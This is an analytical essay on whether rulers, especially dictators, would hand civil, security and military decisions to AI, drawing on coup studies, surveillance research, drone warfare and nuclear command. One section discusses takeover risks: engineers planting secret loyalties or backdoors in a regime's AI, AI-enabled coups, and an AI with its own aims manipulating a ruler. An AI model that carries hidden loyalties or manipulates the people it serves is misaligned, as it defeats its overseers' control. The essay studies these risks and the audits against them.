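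No dataset yet measures delegation to AI across regimes. Building one would require recording, for each office, how many recommendations an AI system made, how many of them were wrong, and how often the responsible official departed from them. Audits or lawsuits could force a few democratic governments to release such records, but researchers could get them from the most insulated rulers only if those rulers volunteered them.

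## Why a ruler might trust machines more, or less, than officials

Generals and ministers have often been more dangerous to dictators than voters have, but Polity scores don't show whether a ruler can trust his officials. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Whether fear of a coup leads a ruler to replace officials with AI depends partly on whether he can trust the machines, and the people who build and run them, more than he trusted the officials.

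### The dictator and his vizier

The loyalty–competence trade-off is a ruler's choice between able officials who could betray him and loyal officials who perform worse. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled it in a 2011 article about dictators and their viziers, the chief ministers of Muslim rulers. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who is building on their work, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off.

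The simple version in their survey has a dictator, a vizier who judges threats for him, and a challenger who wants to overthrow him:

1. A challenger appears. With probability θ (theta) he is weak and cannot win. Otherwise he is strong, and he wins if the vizier helps him.
2. The vizier judges the challenger's strength. He always recognizes a strong challenger. He recognizes a weak one with probability λ (lambda), which measures his competence, and otherwise takes him for a strong one.
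3. The challenger offers the vizier a bribe, b, to change sides. A vizier who knows that the challenger is weak refuses.
4. If the vizier changes sides and the challenger is strong, the vizier collects the bribe. If the challenger is weak, the dictator survives and punishes the vizier, at a cost to him of c.

A vizier who thinks the challenger is strong changes sides if

b > [θ/(1 − θ)] × c × (1 − λ)

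A more competent vizier therefore accepts a smaller bribe. Suppose four challengers in five are weak (θ = 0.8), the vizier loses 10 if punished, and the bribe is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 25.

| | Mediocre vizier (λ = 0.5) | Able vizier (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 challengers | 40 | 8 |
| Chance that a challenger who looks strong is strong | 33% | 71% |
| Smallest bribe he accepts | 20 | 4 |
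| Chance that the bribe is large enough | 20% | 84% |
| Overthrows per 100 challengers | 4 | about 17 |

The mediocre vizier knows that he often mistakes weak challengers for strong ones, so he wants a large bribe before he risks backing one. The able vizier is no greedier, but he can tell when a challenger will probably win. Many dictators would prefer the mediocre vizier because, although the able one raises 32 fewer false alarms, each of which might mean filling the capital with troops for nothing, his service also leads to about 13 more overthrows.

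China offers some evidence that rulers do make this choice. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Bai and Zhou, who found that the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Researchers disagree about what happened after Mao's death. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the Communist Party avoided the trade-off by rotating officials between posts and promoting from within, while Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism still mattered a great deal at the top.

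Companies have the problem too. Egorov and Sonin suggest that Richard Fuld, who ran the bank Lehman Brothers until it failed in 2008, may have surrounded himself with incompetent loyalists because he had seen Goldman Sachs's board members oust their chief executive in 1999. But a company can sue an executive who breaks his contract, even after the boss he betrayed has gone. An overthrown dictator can't punish anyone, and he may lose his life as well as his job. In the later model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat but raises what the dictator stands to lose, so he cares more about loyalty, appoints worse advisers and makes more mistakes. A dictator therefore probably has more to gain from a competent subordinate with no ambitions than an elected leader or a chief executive does.

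### An army strong enough to remove its ruler

The same problem arises with soldiers, because an army strong enough to defeat the ruler's enemies can usually overthrow the ruler too. Many dictators respond by splitting their forces into rival services, promoting relatives, and keeping the best units away from the capital, all of which makes the army worse at fighting.

A strong foreign enemy can reduce a ruler's need to replace his officers with machines. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that officers who seize power also take over the war, so a more dangerous enemy makes seizing power less attractive and the army more loyal. A ruler with no serious enemy abroad may therefore have less reason to count on his generals. Peace removes the foreign pressure to adopt AI but could strengthen the internal reason for it, although such a ruler can also get by with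 a smaller army.

Generals can also betray a ruler without staging a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to fight a popular uprising on the ruler's behalf. In 2011, for example, Egypt's army let Hosni Mubarak fall and then governed the country itself. Paine argues that a competent army is reliable only against radicals who would destroy the whole elite, including the army's officers.

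### What obedient machines would offer

If the dictator replaced his vizier with an AI system that was as good as the able vizier but could not be bribed, he would get 8 false alarms per hundred challengers and no overthrows. A better system that raised λ further would reduce the false alarms without any loss of loyalty. An obedient system also would not form a faction with other officials or refuse to fire on a crowd.

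Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made this argument about security forces in March 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Most debate about these weapons at the time concerned wars between states, but Roff was more worried about dictators using them at home. She drew on the theory that a ruler survives by rewarding the supporters who keep him in power. Until now, those supporters have had to include the people who carry out repression, who can be corrupt, jealous or fickle. Armed machines linked to surveillance would not need to be paid, she argued, and the ruler could stop paying many of his supporters and frighten them into obedience as well.

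Roff accepted that a state would still need institutions full of people, and she offered her scenario as a possibility rather than a forecast. A reader's comment under her post described a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots need remote operators. A ruler would need fewer operators than riot police, could check the digital record of everything they did, and could keep them unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists.

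*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument from soldiers to the rest of the state. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such AI could free a dictator from needing soldiers or civil servants. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay that human enforcers limit a dictatorship's repression because they refuse to do some things, and that AI would remove this limit. The political scientist Rory Truex discussed the passage in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships?*, and The Decoder reported that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons was that too few people would control them.

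There is still little evidence for any of this. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer staff after buying facial recognition, but replacing patrols with cameras is a much smaller step than replacing soldiers with robots. AI also doesn't always obey. Developers train commercial models to refuse many harmful requests, so a ruler who wants an unquestioning enforcer needs a supplier willing to remove those limits, or engineers of his own who can.

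### The engineers who control the system

A ruler who replaces his officers with machines comes to depend on whoever builds, updates and instructs them. In the vizier model, a ruler can protect himself by appointing someone mediocre. That is much harder with engineers, because mediocre ones may break the system. The engineers who run his surveillance network also know better than anyone whether a plot would succeed. In the example, a bribe of only 0.4 is enough to tempt an official with a λ of 0.99.

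A general who wants to seize power has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him. An engineer might only need to change some code or add his own name to the list of people whose orders the AI system accepts. He could also build in a secret loyalty, so that the system obeys the ruler in everything until it switches to obeying someone else.

On the other hand, there are far fewer engineers than policemen, so the ruler can pay the engineers more and watch them more closely. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent providers to prevent coups. A dictator could take the same precautions to protect himself.

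These precautions suit a large country better than a small one. Auditors have to be about as skilled as the engineers they check, and the ruler has to trust them too. China has several capable AI developers, but a poorer dictatorship would probably have to buy its most advanced systems from Chinese or American companies. The governments of those companies may one day want a different ruler there. The ruler may therefore have more to fear from the supplier than from officials, and good reason to delegate less.

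### Manipulating the person at the top

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators should be frightened of AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, a dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a subordinate more powerful than any of these. Because the dictator holds all the power, whoever controls him controls the state, and Harari thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate. In a separate talk, he said that algorithms could take over an authoritarian regime far more easily than a democracy, and that the only thing missing was enough trust from those higher up.

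The argument about concentration is sound. An AI adviser that misled an elected president would still have to get its policy past judges, legislators and newspapers. The argument about paranoia is less convincing. Some courtiers did exploit their rulers' suspicions, but a ruler who suspects everyone may also suspect the machine. He would then be harder to manipulate but would get less use out of it. Someone also has to want to manipulate him, which could be the AI, if it has aims of its own, or the engineers.

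One defence is to use several advisers. Dictators have long kept rival secret services that report on each other, and a ruler could similarly put the same question to AI systems that come from different makers and cannot communicate with each other. If the systems disagree, he knows that something is wrong but may not know which to believe. Agreement doesn't prove they are right, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

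### Models that learn from censored speech

Harari had been more optimistic about AI's usefulness to dictators in 2018, when he suggested that it could turn their concentration of information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued the reverse in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will falsify it, and a model trained on false figures gives false answers. Democracies have trouble with biased algorithms too, but journalists and opposition politicians can expose the errors. In a dictatorship, a wrong prediction may lead to a bad policy, which produces more misleading data for the next model.

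In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea that he calls the authoritarian data problem: people under repression hide what they think, so a model has less to learn from. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a real censorship model from a Chinese company. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger during crises, when people say what they really think. This matters because a censor most needs accuracy during crises.

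Adding more censored posts barely improved the model, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Posts written freely abroad therefore help censors at home, although people abroad don't talk about quite the same things as people at home would if they could speak freely.

Foreign text solves more of the problem now than it did in 2023, because today's large language models learn from text from all over the world. It helps the censor recognize a dangerous post. But the ruler also wants to know how many of his subjects privately agree with the post, and foreign text doesn't contain that information.

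How much this should worry a ruler depends on what he would otherwise rely on. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, had an enormous secret police, yet when he called a mass rally in December 1989 to show how popular he was, the crowd turned on him. Human officials hide bad news because they are afraid, so a machine only has to be less misleading than they are. It may achieve this by using evidence that is hard to falsify, such as satellite pictures of crops or records of electricity use. Some regimes can also survive being badly informed. A commenter on Farrell's post noted that the Chinese Communist Party had governed since 1949 with the help of local officials and informers, and might not need especially good data on what people think. Egorov and Sonin, with Sergei Guriev, found in 2009 that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom. Their explanation is that an oil-rich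 ruler can censor the press, lose touch with reality and still keep power.

The opposite problem is volume. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that human reviewers could no longer keep up, so the big platforms adopted AI to find and remove posts. They had little choice, because AI could read every post, even though it was flawed.

### False alarms and missed plots

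Even when a model has good data, the regime has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the model flags him. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the regime, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. The figures below assume a fairly good system and a country with 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 are plotting against the ruler.

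| Threshold | Plotters flagged | Other people flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 50 | 499,950 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 500 | 49,995 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 2,000 | about 5,000 |

At the low threshold, the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else, yet only about one in a hundred people it flags is a plotter. If the police arrest everyone flagged, half a million families will have a new grievance. At the high threshold, more than a third of the people flagged are plotters, but the system misses 2,000 other plotters.

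Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma, because citizens adapt to surveillance and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening controls and suddenly loosening them, which they call threshold whiplash. Their example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. Local officials had enforced harsh lockdowns for almost three years when protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the rules. This shows that a backlash can force a regime to loosen its controls, but it is weaker evidence about prediction, because the lockdowns were meant to detect infections rather than plotters.

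Some error will always remain, but its size matters. If a better system kept the 99 per cent detection rate and wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of other people, the ruler would miss 50 plotters and wrongly flag about 5,000 innocent people. He could also use the flags only to decide whom to investigate. Human secret policemen face the same dilemma, as the vizier's false alarms show. It is a good reason not to let a machine order arrests by itself, but it gives the ruler no particular reason to prefer officers to machines.

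### Delegating downward and keeping the top decision

These motives suggest that a ruler who fears his subordinates will let AI replace censors, inspectors, clerks and perhaps riot police, whose individual decisions are small and who are numerous, corrupt or unreliable. He will try to keep decisions about war, his succession and the fate of powerful rivals for himself. How much he delegates should depend on whether he fears his officials more than his engineers and suppliers. None of this requires pressure from voters or markets, so a ruler insulated from both could still end up with few human decision-makers between himself and the machines.

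It is less clear that the ruler could keep the top decisions for himself, because he would make them from reports that he has no other way of checking. If the system reports that the northern governor is plotting and recommends removing him, the ruler can agree or risk refusing. If he nearly always agrees, he has delegated that decision too. When people did this work, the army, the Party and the secret police each had an interest in exposing the others' lies, and he could compare their accounts.

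A ruler can test some of what the machines report. He could visit a factory, compare harvest figures with satellite pictures, or have a trusted agent pretend to plot to see whether the system notices. But these tests work best for facts that eventually become known. He may learn of a plot the system missed when the plotters act, but he can't tell a person jailed by mistake from one who would have rebelled. Because he hears about missed plots and not false alarms, he is likely to keep lowering the threshold for arrest until people protest.

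A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use humans to control it. The same applies to a ruler who relies on AI to stay in power. If he keeps a few human auditors, the loyalty–competence trade-off returns, and each auditor matters more than any of the clerks did. If he keeps none, he has to hope that the system's aims match his and that nobody has tampered with it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that governments find it harder to withdraw AI the more of their work they build on it. To be able to switch the system off, the ruler would have to keep employing the officers and clerks he wanted to be rid of, in numbers large enough to run the country without it.

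## Who hands military decisions to machines

An authoritarian ruler may delegate military decisions to AI because an enemy may act faster than his officers can, or because those officers may turn on him. Neither reason depends on elections or markets. Elected governments also face enemies who may act faster than their officers, but they usually have much less reason to fear a coup. If rivalry between states matters most, democracies and autocracies should be handing similar military decisions to machines, but autocracies should be delegating more if the main reason is distrust of soldiers.

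### How much time a human costs

An armed force responding to a threat has to detect an object, identify and track it, decide whether to attack, choose a weapon, fire, and check the result. Computers have done much of the detecting and aiming for decades. People add most of the delay when they identify the target, decide whether to attack, and send a report up the chain of command and wait for an answer.

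Missile defence leaves the least time for a human decision. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. A missile that covers 300 metres a second arrives about 90 seconds later, and one three times as fast arrives in about 30. If an officer needs ten seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, he can approve shots at no more than nine of the slower missiles or three of the faster ones, however good the guns are.

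Navies therefore delegated this decision long ago. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that American ships have carried since 1980, normally fires under an operator's control. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on such weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that picks targets and shoots by itself. The Hoover Institution (2025) points out that the Patriot air-defence system can do the same, and that neither weapon contains any AI in the modern sense. Responding this quickly brings risks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted the system's mistaken identifications and shot down friendly aircraft.

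For small attack drones, jamming is a bigger problem than the pilot's reaction time. A pilot watching the drone's camera can steer within a fraction of a second. But at 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, and the pilot can't steer if the enemy jams the radio link during that time. Onboard software can finish the attack without the link.

Cyber defence lies somewhere between the two. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers in the world within ten minutes, before most administrators knew it existed. Human intruders are slower, though not always by much. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to spread beyond the first computer, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who needs fifteen minutes to read an alert and get permission to disconnect a machine will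 stop the average intruder but not the fastest. Software can disconnect the machine at once, and if the alarm was false, someone can reconnect it later. Because most mistakes of this kind are easy to undo, any kind of government can delegate the decision without much fear.

In all these cases, the time pressure applies to small, recurring decisions. It gives a ruler no reason to let a machine decide whether to start a war.

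### Soldiers a ruler can't trust

Horowitz thought that regime type would also matter. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), he warned that discussions of military robots focused on the United States and other rich democracies and might miss trends elsewhere. In 2018, he restated his argument that autocracies have a special reason to rely on fewer of their people in war because they don't trust them.

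The fullest version of this argument is in Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. To use a fighter squadron, a dictator has to give armed aircraft to pilots who could attack the palace. If the aircraft are remotely piloted or fly themselves, a few loyalists can control many of them from a command post that the regime guards. Horowitz accepts that autocrats may hesitate at first to give machines control of force, because they like to keep it in their own hands, but he expects their distrust of people to outweigh this reluctance over time.

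That gain would weaken another of the dictator's protections, the practice of splitting an army into rival services. Horowitz notes that running robotic units from central posts conflicts with this practice. The ruler would have fewer people to fear, but each would control more weapons.

Democracies have their own reason to want unmanned weapons, since voters dislike seeing soldiers killed. Sauer and Schornig's *Killer drones* argues that the interests and norms often credited with making democracies peaceful also make unmanned systems especially attractive to them. It adds that relying on these systems could make democracies more willing to fight. Countries with small populations and high wages, such as Australia, have another reason, because they struggle to recruit enough soldiers.

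The best statistical evidence is about armed drones. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of which countries had sought and acquired drones. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technical ability strongly predicted which countries got the most advanced ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix features of the two. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies had different reasons for doing so.

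A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), complicates this. It followed countries year by year from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, regime type made no significant difference to whether a country pursued or obtained armed drones. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the researchers attribute to China having begun to export them. The University of Pennsylvania's summary of the research, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. A Majalla reprint of the longer article reports that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them in those years, and that nine of China's eleven customers were non-democratic.

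These results only weakly support the idea that distrust drives autocracies towards machines. If it did, autocracies should also have wanted armed drones more before 2011. Perhaps they did but couldn't get them. Heather Roff suggested in her Duck of Minerva post that regimes unable to build autonomous weapons would buy them, openly or on the black market. What a regime can buy depends on other countries' export policies. The United States later loosened its export rules, and Turkey became a large seller, so the gap may have narrowed since 2019.

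Armed drones are also a poor test of this theory because most need human pilots, so a dictator who buys them still depends on those pilots' loyalty.

### What China's army writes about commanders

The *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the Chinese army's official newspaper, has promised for years that a human commander will make the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the Tokyo political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched the full text of about 145,000 articles that the newspaper published from the start of 2018 to the middle of 2026. Lim used combinations of Chinese keywords to find articles on AI, and among them those that explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility for it.

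| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times | about 15% |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times | about 19% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | | |

The promise of human authority has therefore become more common even relative to the paper's coverage of AI, but by less than the raw counts suggest. The number of articles that connect AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, and the share of them that make the promise can't have risen by much more than a tenth. Most of the growth in promises came from the paper writing more about AI in command.

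The Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, controls the newspaper, so the counts reflect a position the leadership has kept approving. They don't measure what officers believe or how they use the software. A commander who accepts every plan the computer proposes still has final authority as the newspaper uses the term. The keyword method also counts a passing phrase the same as a full argument.

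The writers argue that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war, and they make this case in operational terms more than twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim thinks that defending the commander's role may also be a way of defending the officer corps. American officers have done something similar, with less theoretical justification. Horowitz describes how the US Air Force, run by fighter pilots, was slow to invest in pilotless aircraft.

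In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Only one of the six men Xi Jinping had appointed to the commission in 2022 was left, and he had spent his career investigating officers rather than commanding troops. By August, Xi still had not filled the vacancies.

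Lim cites March 2026 research by Sam Bresnick and two colleagues, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found the army building AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, tracking submarines and helping commanders make decisions. They argued that Chinese leaders don't fully trust the army's chain of command and may be looking to AI to make up for a weak officer corps. If so, AI would give a ruler a new way out of the loyalty–competence trade-off, because he could remove able generals and buy software to replace their ability.

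In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an AI "virtual commander" that researchers had tested at a college of China's National Defence University. It took the top role in large computer war games, which need more senior commanders than the army can spare. An army can learn from such games whether a machine can plan a campaign, but the researchers kept this one in the laboratory, and nobody has delegated a real decision to it.

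Chinese specialists write fairly openly about the considerable obstacles to military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that described barriers to it. People affiliated with the army or its academies wrote 20 of these. The barriers include poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing standards, networks open to attack, and communications that might fail in a major war. Many of the specialists also worried that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly troops or civilians, or start or widen a war. Yet Chinese defence specialists also see AI as a chance to catch up with the United States, which fits the pressure one would expect a weaker great power to feel from a rival.

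AI has improved enormously since 2022, so some of the doubts about trustworthiness may be out of date, but better models won't solve the problem of false reports. Lim found about 340 newspaper articles on AI and the quality of its data, and a growing number on fabricated data, which came up six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim found no suggestion in any of them that officers who fear a purge might falsify the readiness reports from which the AI learns, perhaps because nobody could publish it. The problem affects software that relies on staff reports much more than software that relies on sensors. A colonel who exaggerates his brigade's training doesn't affect a system that recognizes ships in satellite pictures. The commander's assistant does depend on the colonel's reports, and a ruler would need that assistant in order to replace his generals.

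### What American rules require

American officials often say that policy requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, but Horowitz says it doesn't. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't regulate research or prototypes.

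It does require that weapons allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before troops receive them. Systems that defend ships and bases, such as Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews, as are non-lethal systems. All weapons must pass tests and comply with the laws of war.

Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that cannot be recalled after launch. A commander authorizes force, a pilot launches the missile, and its software then finds and destroys an enemy aircraft. He regards this as human judgment, because people made informed decisions to use force and remain accountable for them. That is a reasonable legal position, but the people have still delegated the choice of target. How much they have delegated depends on how many wrong targets the weapon could encounter.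 There may be none over an ocean in wartime. A tank choosing its own targets in a town would encounter many, so Horowitz expects it to need much more supervision.

On paper, then, human control is stronger in the Chinese newspaper article than in the American directive. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the directive binds the Pentagon until a defence secretary changes it, whereas the article has no binding force. But it shows the risk of ranking regimes by their rhetoric.

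The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought these questions into public view in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

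In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over weapons was needless. As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for autonomous weapons that ran on large language models. Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle and said only that its models weren't reliable enough for them, which Horowitz thought was correct at the time. Schneider suspected that the real dispute was over surveillance. Whether it was over weapons or surveillance, Anthropic slowed a government by publicly refusing. A Chinese firm could hardly do that to the army, though it might stall in private.

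An autonomous weapon has to work without a network connection, so a model that runs only in a data centre can't control one, but it can help a headquarters choose the weapon's targets.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The American military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, does that kind of work. Horowitz told Schneider that it gathers secret and public information about a battlefield on one screen and can recommend increasingly specific courses of action.

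The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and overreliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

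The number of targets doesn't show whether people really made the decisions, because the time available for each target depends on how many officers shared the work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which would suggest rubber-stamping if a single officer reviewed them all. Working around the clock and sharing the targets equally, fifty officers would have had more than an hour for each target, and five would have had about seven minutes. Much also depends on whether planners had examined the targets weeks earlier. None of the competing accounts gives figures for how often officers rejected targets and how long they looked at each one.

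The accounts are also less contradictory than they sound. If somebody had failed to update a file that still listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and a human could have approved the strike in good faith, because both used the same bad record. Lim describes the same danger in China, but the American case involved no purges, and reporters could get officials to talk about it.

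Horowitz worries more about this kind of decision than about rogue swarms of drones. People often suffer from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues in which volunteers who monitored instruments with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than volunteers without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and working instruments contradicted it.

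Horowitz told Schneider that soldiers in the field have training and procedures that guard against this, but that presidents and defence secretaries may not. Schneider gave the example of a coding assistant that kept asking for permission to continue. After approving one request after another, Schneider found the setting that approves all of them automatically.

### Jamming over Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the closest thing to a direct test of how rivalry affects delegation, because an autocracy and a democracy have had to solve the same problem on the same front. Each side jams the links between the other's drones and their pilots. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones can now continue to a target on their own if they lose the link in the last kilometre. The software may hold a library of objects it is allowed to hit.

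Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that software which takes over a drone's final approach raises its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Commanders short of drones and pilots would have a strong reason to use the software, whoever governs their country.

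Russia has moved in the same direction. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried an American-designed AI chip and could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and a chip in the wreckage doesn't show how often the drone chose its own target in combat. But if the description is right, Russia delegated more to that drone than Ukraine does when it automates only the last kilometre of flight to a target a pilot has picked, because finding a target is a bigger decision than flying to it.

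Both armies have also used a solution that keeps a human in control. A drone can trail a thin fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which radio jammers can't affect. Russia was the first to use these drones widely, and Ukraine copied them. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so it hasn't replaced autonomy. But its success means that military competition doesn't always push armies to remove the person. Armies need drones that hit their targets, and cable is sometimes a cheaper way to achieve that than autonomy.

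### Who can launch nuclear weapons

Rulers have more reason to keep control of a nuclear launch than of any other decision, yet they may have only minutes to make it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the general staff, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers, who would still have to act on it. Kim Jong Un's 2022 law addresses the same fear by ordering a nuclear strike "automatically" if an attack endangers his command.

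In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Modern AI might recognize a false alarm better than the old system did and give leaders more time. But it would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones, and an officer used to its being right might be less willing than Petrov was to overrule it.

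Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear command the more confident they are that some of their weapons would survive a first strike. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. He also thinks regime type has a separate influence, because an autocrat may fear that officers would disobey a launch order and may prefer fewer people between himself and the weapons. The two influences are hard to separate in practice. Vladimir Putin has promoted Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, while the general in charge of American bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia is more autocratic than the United States, but its conventional forces are also weaker, and Horowitz uses that weakness to explain its interest.

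A state might also automate a launch, or pretend to, to frighten its enemies. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, while the others read that humans controlled the launch. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when it was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable.

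The effects are modest, and a survey about an imaginary crisis is weak evidence about a real one. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that a state could bluff about delegating, since it would never show an enemy the source code. But they think an autocrat might be more convincing because he is known to distrust his army. If so, that reputation would help him whether or not he had delegated anything.

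Several of the largest powers have promised not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement took a year of hard diplomacy, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Two months before the Lima agreement, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul that included a similar commitment, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Britain and France have made comparable promises. Horowitz's list of states that have done so does not include Russia.

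The 2024 statement remains in place under a new American president, but it is still not binding. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Donald Trump and Xi could reaffirm it. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding as informal. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported one practical result, a channel for communicating about AI safety.

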